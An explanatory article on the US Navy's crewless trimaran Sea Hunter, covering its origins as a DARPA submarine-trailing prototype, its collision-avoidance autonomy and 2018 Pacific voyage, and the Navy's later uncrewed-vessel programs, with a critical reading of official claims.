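# Sea Hunter: the US Navy's crewless submarine-tracking ship and the debate over naval autonomy

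## What is Sea Hunter, and why did DARPA want a submarine tracker without a crew?

Sea Hunter is a US Navy ship that sails with nobody aboard. It is an unarmed trimaran, 132 feet long, with a narrow central hull and a smaller outrigger hull on each side. The defense contractor Leidos built it for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that pays for high-risk research. DARPA christened it in Portland, Oregon, on April 7, 2016. Such vessels are called uncrewed surface vessels, or USVs, though official texts often say "unmanned". Sea Hunter came from a program named for the ship's job, the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) program. The ship later passed to the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science arm, and then to the fleet.

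### A quiet target, easily lost

A diesel-electric submarine charges its batteries by running its engines at or just below the surface, where it can take in air. Once it dives, it runs on the batteries, and an electric motor turning slowly makes very little noise. Navies find submarines mainly by listening, so a diesel boat moving slowly through a noisy coastal sea can get close to a fleet unheard. Dillow (2016), in *Inside the Navy's New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship*, recalled that in 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced a few miles from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Diesel boats are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so many more navies can afford them.

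After finding a submarine, a navy has to keep tracking it, because its last known position quickly goes out of date. A submarine that slips away at 5 knots could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles after six hours, a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After a day, the circle covers about 45,000. The hunters then have to start searching again unless they have tracked the submarine continuously. A crewed destroyer that follows one submarine for a month is unavailable for other missions.

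DARPA wanted a ship that could follow a submarine continuously without having to hide. Its notice inviting bids, *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), sought a vessel to provide "continuous overt trail of threat submarines". A ship that must stay hidden has to listen in silence, but an overt tracker can use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, so it works even on a silent submarine. Each pulse gives away the ship's position, which is a serious risk for a crew near a hostile submarine but a small one if nobody is aboard. This is roughly the "fundamentally different operational risk calculus" that DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) promised.

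In the concept as it stood around the end of 2012, another sensor, such as a patrol aircraft or a field of listening buoys, would make the first detection. The crewless ship would sprint to the area and use medium-frequency sonar to confirm that a submarine was there and narrow down its position. Higher-frequency sonar in the main hull would maintain contact as the ship moved closer. At close range, magnetometers would add detail by detecting the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and a very high-frequency sonar would build an acoustic picture good enough to identify the individual submarine. The ship would then follow the submarine for weeks and report its position by satellite, leaving any attack to other forces.

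For this to work, the follower has to be faster than the submarine and outlast it. DARPA called the speed requirement "propulsive overmatch" on its *ACTUV* program page and wanted to meet it at a fraction of a submarine's size and cost. Cheap submarines force a rich navy to spend heavily on defense, and Scott Littlefield, DARPA's program manager, also hoped to reverse that ratio. In SciTechDaily's *DARPA Grants Phase 2-4 Contract for Unmanned Sub-Hunting Vessel* (2012), a reprint of the agency's announcement, he spoke of negating the threat at a tenth of what adversaries pay to build the submarines.

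### How a trimaran won

DARPA put the idea to industry in early 2010, according to *Maritime Autonomy* (Antanitus, 2016), an account by a Leidos manager on the project. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was one of six companies that drew up rival concepts in the first phase, according to Shephard Media's *SAIC to develop autonomous unmanned surface vessel concept for DARPA*. SAIC received $2 million for six months' work, and its rivals included Northrop Grumman and QinetiQ.

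The U.S. Naval Institute reported that DARPA expected these teams to propose semi-submersibles, which ride almost entirely under water. Antanitus compared them to a submarine at periscope depth. SAIC's engineers simulated submersible designs alongside ordinary single and twin hulls, and found to their surprise that a main hull with two outriggers was faster, steadier and cheaper to maintain, according to Pressman (2019), in *'A.I., Captain'*. This is physically plausible, because a long, thin hull makes small waves and so wastes less power at speed, and the outriggers keep it from rolling badly. Roger Krone, the chief executive of Leidos, thought it helped that the company was not a shipbuilder and had no design style of its own to defend.

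In August 2012, DARPA announced that it had chosen SAIC to design and build the ship. The contract was worth about $58 million, plus a $1 million option for the final test phase (Rees, 2012). SAIC split into two companies the following year, and the one that took the name Leidos kept the project. Construction began in 2014 at a yacht builder in Washington State and finished at the Vigor yard in Portland, where the ship entered the water on January 27, 2016.

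The design brief assumed that no one would step aboard at any point in the ship's operating cycle. A ship designed this way needs no bunks, galley or toilets. It also needs less reserve buoyancy, the spare watertight volume that keeps a damaged hull afloat, and fewer of the features that protect a warship's crew. The weight and space saved can go to fuel and equipment. The designers also left out handrails, partly because the Navy wanted the ship to be hard for strangers to board.

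The idea that nobody would step aboard did not last long. On the first trips along the Columbia River, Pressman reported, the Leidos testers found that they needed handrails after all, along with an anti-skid coating on the deck. They also bolted on a small pilot's cabin. Rus Cook, the company's program manager for the ship, compared the effect to "a roof rack on a Corvette". DARPA had already partly retreated from the idea. On the day of the christening, DARPA (2016) described interior spaces that people could reach for maintenance but that would not support a permanent crew. This weaker requirement kept most of the savings. The rails proved useful later, when engineers had to climb aboard in mid-ocean on the voyage to Hawaii.

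### Range, and what "70 days" assumes

Sea Hunter displaces 145 long tons fully loaded and 100 without fuel or payload, according to the ceremony program (DARPA, 2016). Fuel accounts for about 40 tons, more than a quarter of the loaded weight. The top speed is 27 knots. The ship can operate in sea state 5, with waves of roughly six to eight feet or more, and survive sea state 7, with waves up to about 20 feet. Two diesel engines drive separate shafts, so the ship can keep moving if one fails. The hull is fiberglass over a foam core.

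Dillow put the range at 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, a distance that takes just under 35 days to cover. But DARPA most often cited an endurance of 70 days, and other accounts of the requirement give figures from 60 to 90 days.

The mission explains how the two numbers fit together. In DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016), a press call on the eve of the ceremony, Littlefield described the 70 days as a notional voyage in which the ship would travel to a point in the ocean, loiter there, trail a submarine for a while, and return home. Covering 10,000 miles in 70 days requires an average speed of 6 knots. The true average could be somewhat higher, since a ship burns less fuel per mile at low speed. Antanitus told the Naval Institute that at 8 knots Sea Hunter could go from San Diego to Sydney and back, then on to Yokosuka in Japan, with fuel to spare. That trip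 is roughly 19,000 nautical miles and would take about 100 days.

So 70 days is believable for a ship that spends much of its time waiting and then follows a slow target. A diesel submarine on batteries is usually slow, because high speed drains them in hours. But a trail with many sprints would be shorter, and Littlefield said the ship would not last 70 days if it ran at top speed throughout.

### Does the cost argument hold?

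The most widely repeated figure was the daily running cost. Pressman put it at $20,000 for Sea Hunter and $700,000 for a crewed destroyer on similar missions, and traced the comparison to a study produced for DARPA. At those rates, a 70-day patrol would cost $1.4 million instead of $49 million, and the money needed to run one destroyer would run 35 Sea Hunters.

The ratio overstates the smaller ship's advantage, because a destroyer carries missiles, guns, helicopters and a powerful air-defense radar and can sink the submarine it is following, while Sea Hunter can only follow. The comparison is fair for the hours a destroyer would otherwise spend on plain trailing, which DARPA hoped to free up, but it is of little use for judging whether such ships could replace destroyers. The estimate also came from the agency that was promoting the ship. Littlefield said his range of $15,000 to $20,000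 a day came from a cost model for some future "operational mode", and in April 2016 nobody had operated such a ship. An early prototype needs far more help than a model of a mature fleet allows for. On the Hawaii trip, an escort vessel with support staff trailed Sea Hunter.

DARPA's target was a construction cost of $20 million a ship in series production, and Littlefield expected the first to cost $22 million to $23 million, which is close for a prototype. His estimate left out design and software. The program's total budget gives an idea of how much those added. The ACTUV lines for fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in the 2013 budget book and in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) add up to about $98 million, though the 2015 figure was still a request. Most of that is a one-time expense, so it adds much more to the average cost per ship if the Navy buys only a few.

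DARPA's stronger arguments do not depend on the 35-to-1 ratio. Littlefield argued that the Navy's crewed warships are extremely capable but too few to be everywhere at once, and that a cheap ship adds numbers. He also called Sea Hunter "attritable", meaning that in an all-out war a commander could accept losing some of these ships to reduce the danger to crewed ones. Pressman compared the crewless ships, which would track submarines and clear mines, to "pawns" in chess, and the crewed ships to the king and queen.

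An unarmed ship that openly follows a submarine is an easy target once shooting starts, and even in peacetime another navy might try to board it. Littlefield answered that the collision-avoidance software would steer the ship away from anything that came too close, and that a fully operational ship would have no controls for boarders to seize. He conceded that boarders might well disable it. Trailing is therefore most useful before a war, when sinking or seizing a US government vessel would be a grave provocation.

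### Who is in control

DARPA asked for Sea Hunter to have supervised autonomy, in which software steers the ship while a person watches and can step in. As a fallback, it kept remote control, in which a person steers from a distance and the craft does nothing without a command. A fully autonomous ship would carry out its mission with nobody supervising. Press accounts blurred these differences by calling Sea Hunter a drone, a robot and a self-driving ship.

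DARPA's term was sparse supervisory control. Littlefield explained on the press call that a human is in charge but is "not joy-sticking the vessel around". In his example, a person orders the ship to go to a certain patch of ocean and wait. The software plans the route and avoids other traffic under the international collision rules. Once the ship is there, a person has to give it the next task, perhaps to move to another point and search for a submarine. If the ship detects one, it starts trailing it without further orders, but every change of mission needs a human command.

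"Sparse" supervision leaves a lot to the software. The program page lists "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary" among the things ACTUV had to achieve, so once a supervisor had chosen to trail a submarine, the software would work out how to respond to its evasive turns. The supervision might also have gaps. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010) described a supervisor on shore who would set broad objectives and monitor the ship over an intermittent satellite link. By the christening, DARPA was describing a vessel "under human supervision at all times". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless supervision includes periods when the person cannot reach the ship.

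### Did it ever track a submarine?

The main sonar was Raytheon's Modular Scalable Sonar System, a medium-frequency, hull-mounted set that can search both by listening and by sending out pulses. According to Shephard Media's *Raytheon to supply MS3 for ACTUV programme*, it was meant to detect, locate and track contacts without human operators. Raytheon finished delivering it in November 2015. The earlier budget books record preliminary assessments of sonar performance in 2012 and plans to finish testing the ship's sensors on a smaller stand-in boat in 2014.

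By the time the ship was christened, DARPA was already discussing other jobs for it. Littlefield said the Navy did not want a "one-trick pony" and described the ship as a truck for many kinds of payload. The payload trials that DARPA (2018) later listed fit that description, and none involved a submarine. They were a successful test in September 2016 with TALONS, a towed parasail that lifts sensors and antennas high above the water, and at-sea tests in August 2017 with equipment for dealing with mines.

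Littlefield had submarine trials in mind. The US Navy has no diesel submarines, so when a reporter asked what Sea Hunter would practice on, he suggested either an American nuclear submarine with artificial limits, such as on its speed, or a foreign navy's submarine. He had not yet decided which. A search found no published account of any such trial.

Since the spring of 2016, a contrary claim has circulated that Sea Hunter had already tracked a submarine from a kilometer away. This may be a garbled account of collision-avoidance tests that Antanitus wrote about in January 2016, in which a stand-in boat kept at least one kilometer away from other surface vessels.

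The silence is weak evidence either way, since navies rarely publish how well a sonar performs against a submarine, and a successful trial might well be secret. But when the Office of Naval Research took over the ship, it still listed automated processing of sensor data as something to develop, and a tracker with no sonar operator aboard depends on that. According to the public record, the ship has the speed and range to follow a diesel submarine and a sonar built for the purpose, but nobody has publicly shown that it could keep track of a submarine that was trying to get away.

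## How does Sea Hunter steer itself, and what did the voyage to Hawaii and back show?

DARPA and Leidos have published far more about how Sea Hunter avoids other ships than about how it would follow a submarine. The steering software repeatedly detects nearby vessels, estimates where each is heading, checks whether any will come too close, and changes course or speed when the collision rules require it. Leidos built the software partly from existing code, including a control system that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed for Mars rovers and work from DARPA's contests for self-driving cars.

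### The collision rules

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as COLREGS, date from 1972. US law applies them to government vessels as well as private ones, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*. When two vessels in sight of each other risk colliding, the rules usually make one of them the "give-way" vessel, which must keep clear. The other, the "stand-on" vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the first can predict where it will be.

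A vessel that overtakes another has to keep clear of it. Overtaking means approaching from a direction where, at night, only the other ship's stern light would be visible. A vessel in any doubt must assume that it is overtaking, under the US wording in OpenJurist's *Conduct of Vessels in Sight of One Another*. Two powered vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, as *COLREG Rules* summarizes it, and should avoid passing ahead if it can.

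The type of vessel can override the crossing rule. A powered ship normally has to keep out of the way of a sailboat, a boat fishing with nets, or a ship whose work keeps it from maneuvering freely, whichever side the other vessel comes from. Mariners recognize these vessels partly by the lights they show at night and the black shapes they hoist by day. A dredger at work, for example, hoists a ball, a diamond and another ball in a vertical line.

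The stand-on vessel normally holds its course, but it may maneuver if the other vessel fails to give way, and it must maneuver once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. The software therefore also has to recognize when another vessel is breaking the rules.

Every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", which is difficult for a ship with nobody aboard. In fog, ships sound whistles, bells and gongs. The rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters apply only when vessels can see each other, so when fog hides them from each other, neither has the right to hold its course. Radar works almost as well in fog as in clear weather, so a ship that relies on it needs another way to tell which rules apply.

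### From radar echo to rudder

On a DARPA press call in 2016, Littlefield said Sea Hunter had two Furuno navigation radars working in different frequency bands and a smaller third radar, so it could still detect other ships if one failed. He said it also received the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signals in which larger ships broadcast their identity and position. He put the threshold for carrying AIS at 300 tons, so many yachts and fishing boats do not show up on it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*, the ship tracked its own position with GPS and an inertial navigation system, which estimates movement from measured accelerations and turns.

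Radar was the main sensor at first. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015), a request for ideas from industry, called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting other ships but less suitable for telling a sailboat from a powered vessel. DARPA wanted cameras or laser sensors that could image ships from 4 to 15 kilometers away, and software to read their lights and shapes. A year later, Littlefield's team was developing software to classify ships from camera images and working with the Office of Naval Research on a pair of cameras that would estimate distance by comparing their two views.

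Neither DARPA nor Leidos has publicly described how the software turns these readings into tracks. Ships generally use a computer to link successive radar echoes from the same object and estimate its course and speed. The computer then projects both vessels' movements to find the closest point of approach, meaning how near they will pass and when. Sea Hunter's software must do something similar, because it cannot apply the rules without determining whether there is a risk of collision.

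Leidos designed the software to run several decision-making programs at once, with further logic to choose among their proposals. On the test boat, the chosen course and speed went to an autopilot, which controlled the rudder and engines.

The remote operators who set the ship's missions also talk by radio with the crews of other ships, whose calls reach them over a satellite link. Littlefield said the team preferred this to giving the ship "some kind of a Siri-like artificial voice". It is unclear what else triggers a request for human help, or what the ship does if it needs help while the link is down. Crewless craft often fall back on slowing down or stopping, and the collision rules allow a ship to do either when it needs more time to assess a situation.

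### One crossing, worked through

Suppose Sea Hunter is heading north at 10 knots. A motor vessel 3 nautical miles ahead and 3 miles to starboard is heading west, also at 10 knots. Each is 3 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide there in 18 minutes. Until then, the other vessel stays on the same compass bearing, northeast, while the distance shrinks from 4.2 miles to zero. The rules treat a steady bearing on an approaching vessel as a sign of collision risk.

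The other vessel is on Sea Hunter's starboard side, so Sea Hunter must give way. If it immediately turns 45 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed, it passes behind the other vessel. The two are closest after about 13 minutes, at 1.6 miles apart.

A 45-degree turn to port would produce the same gap of 1.6 miles, but it would take Sea Hunter across the other vessel's bow, which it should avoid under the rules, and the closest approach would come after 31 minutes instead of 13. A program that compared only the smallest distance between the ships would rate the two turns equally.

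The rules also call for early action and for changes of course large enough for the other crew to notice. A 10-degree turn to starboard would leave a gap of less than 0.4 miles, and the other crew might not notice the turn. Waiting nine minutes before making the 45-degree turn would halve the gap to 0.8 miles.

Littlefield called the choice between giving way and standing on "primarily a geometry kind of question", and in this crossing it is. When the other vessel approaches from the port side, the choice also depends on what kind of vessel it is. Sea Hunter should hold its course if it meets a motor vessel but has to give way to a sailboat under sail. The two could have the same position, course and speed on radar, so the software has to know which kind it is dealing with.

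### Trials before the ocean crossing

Leidos started by running about 26,000 simulations of more than 750 meeting, crossing and overtaking scenarios, which former Navy officers helped to write. It also wrote a program to score how well each run followed the rules. Good scores are evidence of safety at sea only if the simulator simulates the water realistically, the scoring matches the judgment of experienced mariners, and the scenarios cover what the ship will meet. The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can list every odd thing that other boats do.

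While the ship was under construction, Leidos installed the software on a stand-in, a work boat of about 40 feet called Pathfinder. Leidos (2014) reported 42 days at sea and 101 scenarios in which the boat stayed at least a kilometer from another vessel. Each scenario involved only one other vessel. Avoiding several vessels is harder, because a turn that avoids one can put the boat in front of another. The rules for encounters cover vessels in pairs, and they provide no simple answer when a ship should hold its course for one vessel and turn away from a second.

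Pathfinder also made a 35-mile trip along the Mississippi coast to Pascagoula. According to Leidos, only the autonomy system controlled the boat, using a stored chart and its radars. The boat avoided shallow water, buoys and other traffic without a preplanned route. Observers rode along but did not steer. In one respect, the trip was a tougher test than the later ocean crossing because the boat had much less room to maneuver.

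At the christening in April 2016, DARPA announced that the system's automated lookouts let the ship operate safely near crewed vessels "in all weather and traffic conditions, day or night". But Benecki (2016), in *DARPA Christens (Mostly) Autonomous Vessel*, reported that the engineers admitted Sea Hunter could not yet understand the lights, shapes and sounds that the rules define. It also could not tell a powered vessel from a sailboat or from a ship restricted in its ability to maneuver. Littlefield said an experiment on a separate craft had shown that recognizing sound signals was feasible, but Sea Hunter could not do it. For the first tests, a qualified operator would stay aboard in a removable cockpit.

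DARPA's announcement was too strong, because a ship that cannot recognize a fog signal does not keep the lookout that the rules require in all weather. A Leidos spokesman told Benecki that Sea Hunter could make up for its limited knowledge by keeping well away from all other traffic. That is reasonable in the open ocean, where a ship that changes course early enough, before any risk of collision, never has to work out who should give way. It is much less useful in a crowded strait, where there is no room to stay clear of everyone. The spokesman said that places like the Strait of Malacca were outside the current scope, though feasible with enough money.

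The ship's first sea trials tested the hull and machinery. Off San Diego in the summer of 2016, with a pilot aboard, Sea Hunter met or beat all its targets for speed, maneuverability, stability and fuel consumption, according to *Leidos Completes Initial Performance Tests Of DARPA ACTUV USV* (Ball, 2016).

Tests of the sensors and autonomy software began in October. In November, Leidos (2016) reported that the ship had completed a mission with several waypoints while nobody directed its course or speed. The company had also tested the control station from which a person ashore or on another ship could supervise Sea Hunter and give it new tasks.

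DARPA's *ACTUV "Sea Hunter" Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) reports that between February and September 2017, Sea Hunter passed three increasingly difficult tests of whether it followed the collision rules. DARPA called the scenarios operationally realistic but did not disclose how many other vessels took part, how close they came or whether anyone had to intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were. The engineers seem to have narrowed the gap they admitted to in 2016. By 2019, Pressman was describing a ship that used cameras as well as radar to assess other craft and choose a maneuver. But there are no public figures for how often it identifies a vessel correctly or how well it reads lights and shapes.

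### To Hawaii and back

The Navy wanted an ocean crossing with "no human hands on" to show that large crewless ships were ready for more investment. Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back in the autumn of 2018. In the caption to *Sea Hunter*, a photograph dated October 2018, Johnston (2019) described the round trip as recently completed. Many accounts date the voyage to 2019 because Leidos announced it on January 31 of that year.

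The escort ship carried 14 support staff. About 1,500 nautical miles from San Diego, roughly two-thirds of the way to Hawaii, Sea Hunter was cruising at 10 knots in nine-foot swells when one of its engines shut down. Keith Crabtree, a Leidos systems engineer, and other support staff crossed to Sea Hunter in an inflatable boat. They climbed aboard, traced the fault to a software setting, corrected it and restarted the engine in under an hour, according to Pressman. The navigation and collision-avoidance systems worked normally throughout.

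Sea Hunter went on to Pearl Harbor and then made the return trip in 10 days without incident. The direct distance is about 2,200 nautical miles, which gives an average of a little over 9 knots, so the ship cannot have lost much time on the way. Pressman put the round trip at more than 4,000 miles, and Leidos (2019) at about 5,000 nautical miles.

People probably also went aboard at times other than the shutdown. Leidos's announcement, carried by Seapower (2019), said the ship made the voyage without a single crew member "except very short-duration boardings" by people from the escort, who checked the electrical and propulsion systems. Leidos did not say how many boardings there were.

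Sea Hunter crossed the Pacific without a crew in the sense that nobody lived aboard, stood watch there or steered it from its own cockpit. But skilled engineers were a short boat ride away and had to make that trip at least once. Sea Hunter might have reached Hawaii on its other engine, and a later design might let a supervisor correct such a setting by satellite, but the voyage tested neither possibility. It also did not test whether the ship could run for months without anyone touching the machinery, as the original mission would have required. Congress later addressed that question with reliability rules for such ships.

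The crossing was good evidence that the software could hold a course for weeks in the open ocean and that the hull could handle the swell, but weak evidence of how well Sea Hunter deals with traffic. A ship in the middle of the Pacific can go for long periods without meeting another vessel, and when it does, it usually has miles of room to turn. Leidos did not publish how many vessels Sea Hunter met or how it responded to them. The escort's crew could also watch for other ships, so even a passage without incident would not show how well Sea Hunter keeps a lookout by itself. Traffic was heaviest near the two harbors, and the published accounts do not describe how the ship handled it.

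### The navigation record up to 2026

Sea Hunter returned to Hawaii in 2026 for Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational naval exercise that ran from June 24 to July 31, according to the U.S. Navy's *News Around the Fleet* (2026). Leidos (2026) reported in September that the ship had operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. The ship had covered the same route on its return leg in 2018, so the distance is not new. Making the passage without an escort or any boardings would be a clear advance, but Leidos did not say whether the ship was escorted or boarded.

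The company also reported more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of autonomous operation. These totals cover all of Leidos's vessels and autonomy software, not just Sea Hunter. Dividing the miles by the hours gives an average of about 14 knots, well above the 10 knots at which Sea Hunter cruised to Hawaii. Either faster vessels covered many of the miles or the two totals count different things.

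Leidos described the hours as "safe" but did not report how often a person had to take over or how many close encounters there were. Those numbers would be better evidence of how well the software works than the mileage is. Littlefield made a similar point in 2016 when he compared Sea Hunter to Google's self-driving cars, which had covered over a million miles and still had a person in the driver's seat.

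Sea Hunter's sister ship, Seahawk, which Leidos delivered in 2021, has since deployed with an aircraft carrier's strike group and demonstrated the newest capability. Leidos reported that Seahawk followed its assigned waypoints without GPS, then resumed using GPS while staying on track. This is useful to a warship because an enemy can jam satellite signals or broadcast false ones. A ship can use inertial navigation instead, but small errors build up, so a ten-minute test is much easier than a ten-day one. Neither Leidos nor Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026), which relayed the company's description, gave the length of the test or the size of the error. Leidos also said the ship can automatically avoid restricted areas and switch to another communications path if the main link fails.

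Almost everything public about how well these ships navigate comes from Leidos, DARPA or the Navy, which all have an interest in the program's success. No independent test of Sea Hunter's collision avoidance appears to be public. The closest thing to an outside review is a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published six years after Sea Hunter first went to sea. GAO examined how the Navy was managing four of its medium and large uncrewed prototype efforts, and recommended that it develop criteria and schedules for evaluating the prototypes.

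## What became of the Navy's plans for ships like Sea Hunter?

The Navy used Sea Hunter as a test ship for about eight years and changed its mind several times about what kind of crewless fleet to buy. In September 2026 it ordered 30 medium-sized vessels from three companies, not including Leidos. It wants the new vessels mainly to carry containers of sensors or weapons.

### From DARPA to the fleet

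DARPA announced in early 2018 that it had handed Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research. The ship then moved to Surface Development Squadron One, an experimental squadron in San Diego. According to ExecutiveGov's *Navy forms new squadron to support fleet experimentation USV integration*, the Navy formed the squadron by renaming its Zumwalt destroyer squadron and assigned it to fit crewless ships into the fleet. Defense Daily's *Navy Moves Sea Hunter From ONR To SURFDEVRON One* reported that four Navy offices signed an agreement on who would be responsible for what. In May 2022, the Navy added a smaller unit just for experiments with crewless vessels (U.S. Navy, 2022).

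The Office of Naval Research ordered a second ship in December 2017, almost a year before Sea Hunter's voyage to Hawaii. Leidos first called it Sea Hunter II and delivered it as Seahawk in April 2021, under a contract worth $35.5 million, according to Shephard Media's *USN receives Seahawk unmanned vessel*. The contract's value was more than 50% higher than Littlefield's estimate for Sea Hunter, which covered only construction.

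Seahawk has the same trimaran hull form as Sea Hunter, but Leidos reworked the machinery so that people would need to board less often. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) quotes Dan Brintzinghoffer, a Leidos vice president at the time of delivery, as saying that every mechanical and electrical system could run for months without maintenance or a crew. He was describing the design, and no public test result supports the claim.

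Both ships joined a Pacific Fleet exercise for crewless systems in 2021 and the RIMPAC exercise in 2022. In 2023, they left for a deployment of about five months in the Western Pacific with two other crewless ships. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* gives that year, and the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) lists the two ships in exercises numbered 23.1 and 23.2. Some accounts date the deployment to 2024, probably because a five-month trip that began in late summer would have ended in January 2024.

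In January 2026, Captain Garrett Miller, who led the San Diego group, told a conference that the two ships "will no longer be experimental vessels" and would come under fleet control that year (Breaking Defense, *No longer 'experimental'*, 2026). The Navy formally transferred Seahawk to Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1 on April 14 (Eshleman, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*, 2026). There seems to be no public record of a similar ceremony for Sea Hunter, but Davidson (2026) wrote that month that one of the squadron's divisions had been operating it. The move from christening to fleet service took ten years.

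### Many hulls, fewer eggs in each

While Sea Hunter was changing hands, the Navy's main reason for wanting crewless ships changed. DARPA had wanted to follow submarines cheaply, but the Navy now wanted to spread its sensors and missiles over more ships, an idea it calls Distributed Maritime Operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes the aim as avoiding "putting too many eggs into one basket".

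Most American destroyers have about 96 missile cells, or vertical launch tubes. If an enemy sinks one destroyer, the Navy loses all 96 cells and some 300 people. If the same number of cells is spread across a dozen crewless ships, the enemy has to find and hit a dozen targets. A ship also reveals its position when it switches on its radar, so a commander might prefer to have a crewless ship do it, well away from the carrier.

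A small ship with missiles and no crew has little to defend itself with. It also depends on other ships or aircraft for targeting data, sent over radio links that an enemy will try to jam.

The Navy opened competitions for two kinds of ship in 2019. The medium unmanned surface vessel (MUSV) would mostly carry sensors, and the large one (LUSV) would mostly carry missiles. In *US Navy releases request for proposals for Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, promised a contract for one medium prototype by the end of that year. L3 Technologies won the contract in July 2020 for just under $35 million, with options for up to eight more vessels, according to NAVSEA's *Navy Awards Contract for Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle Prototype* (2020). Two months later, the Navy awarded six companies a total of about $42 million to study the large ship, according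 to NAVSEA's *US Navy Awards Studies Contracts for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2020).

Under the Navy's budget plan for fiscal 2024, the first large ship would have cost $315 million, more than 15 times DARPA's target for a Sea Hunter in series production.

### Missiles in a shipping container

The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office had meanwhile built crewless prototypes in a project called Ghost Fleet Overlord. It spent about $370 million over three years and gave the Navy four vessels in 2022. One of them, Ranger, fired an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher in 2021 while running the same family of Leidos software as Sea Hunter.

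The Navy seems most likely to use the Mk 70 launcher, which packs four cells into a shipping container. It can fire the SM-6, designed mainly for air defense, and the Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile for attacking targets on land. Because the launcher is in a container, the Navy can buy it separately from the ship. The ship can then be a simple hull built to commercial standards, and a port crane can swap missiles for sensors or supplies.

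The 2021 firing was good evidence that this kind of launcher works on the deck of such a ship. But a planned test shot leaves out most of what makes combat difficult, such as finding a target and keeping communications open under attack, so the firing was not evidence that a crewless ship could fight.

Sea Hunter could not do this job. With full tanks, it can carry only about five tons of payload, according to its listed weights. In 2025 the Navy asked for vessels that could carry two 40-foot containers weighing up to 36 metric tons each. Even the smallest vessel it asked for had to carry one 24-ton container.

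At least one other ship imitates Sea Hunter's hull. In 2020, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton drew attention to a Chinese trimaran that looks almost identical from the outside. Little is public about its software, sonar or endurance, so the resemblance doesn't show whether it can do the same work.

### Why Congress held the programs back

Congress doubted that the engines could run for weeks with nobody to repair them, and that the software was mature enough for the ships to operate by themselves. Members also questioned the Navy's plan for buying the ships. Outside critics argued that the Navy had not worked out how it would use and support them, a complaint that fits with GAO's 2022 advice to set criteria for judging the prototypes. The defense act for fiscal 2021 put limits on both programs.

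In December 2025, a new defense act replaced those limits with a more specific test. Any contract to build a medium or large crewless ship must now require a demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours (30 days), during which nobody may maintain or repair the main propulsion or electrical systems. The Navy cannot accept a vessel until the Navy secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded. Before then, it can finance no more than 80 percent of the contract, or 90 percent for a small business.

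Sea Hunter's crossing to Hawaii would have failed this test, because engineers had to come aboard after about six days to restart an engine. DARPA's hypothetical 70-day submarine hunt was more than twice as long as the new requirement.

The test is still easier than an ocean voyage in one way, because the law allows the builder to run it on land. An engine on a test stand does not roll, take in salt air or burn fuel from a tank that waves have shaken for a month. The test also covers only machinery, so it would not show whether the software can recognize a fishing boat.

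Another section of the act barred construction contracts for the Navy's newest program until the secretary certified that the ships would be purpose-built to operate without "human support systems". The Navy's request to industry had included, as a lower priority, living space for eight people for up to 14 days. Bunks would help in early trials, as Sea Hunter's bolted-on cabin did, but they use space and money that the design was supposed to save.

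### One program replaces another, twice

In 2025 the Navy merged its programs for medium and large crewless ships into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, or MASC. It sent a request to industry on July 28 and gave companies two weeks to respond. The request specified what each of three sizes of vessel had to carry, how fast and how far, and let bidders choose the shape. The Navy hoped to have prototypes within 18 months of an award.

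Under the new requirement, the main version had to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate seas with 25 metric tons on deck, which suits a ship that has to keep up with a fleet and deliver missiles. Sea Hunter can go much farther at about half that speed, which suits a ship that waits for submarines and follows them.

In March 2026 the Navy cancelled the MASC competition, less than a year after it began, and started what it calls the MUSV marketplace, bringing back the name of the older medium program. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that years of work with Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships, together with private investment, had made further government-funded prototypes unnecessary. Companies would bring vessels already close to production, and those that passed tests at sea could receive production orders without another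 competition.

The Navy's plans kept the containers and much of the original purpose. Gassler and Trinque compared crewless vessels to the Scouting Force of a century ago, whose ships searched ahead of the battle fleet. They expected crewed ships to keep command of the crewless ones and do most of the heavy fighting.

C4ISRNET's *US Navy selects companies for at sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) reported that about $2.1 billion was available from a 2025 spending law, and that there was "some consternation" among companies that had prepared for MASC. The 720-hour rule applies to any program for medium crewless vessels, so it covers the marketplace. The restriction on crew facilities names only MASC, so it seems to have lapsed with the program.

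### Seven contenders and 30 ships

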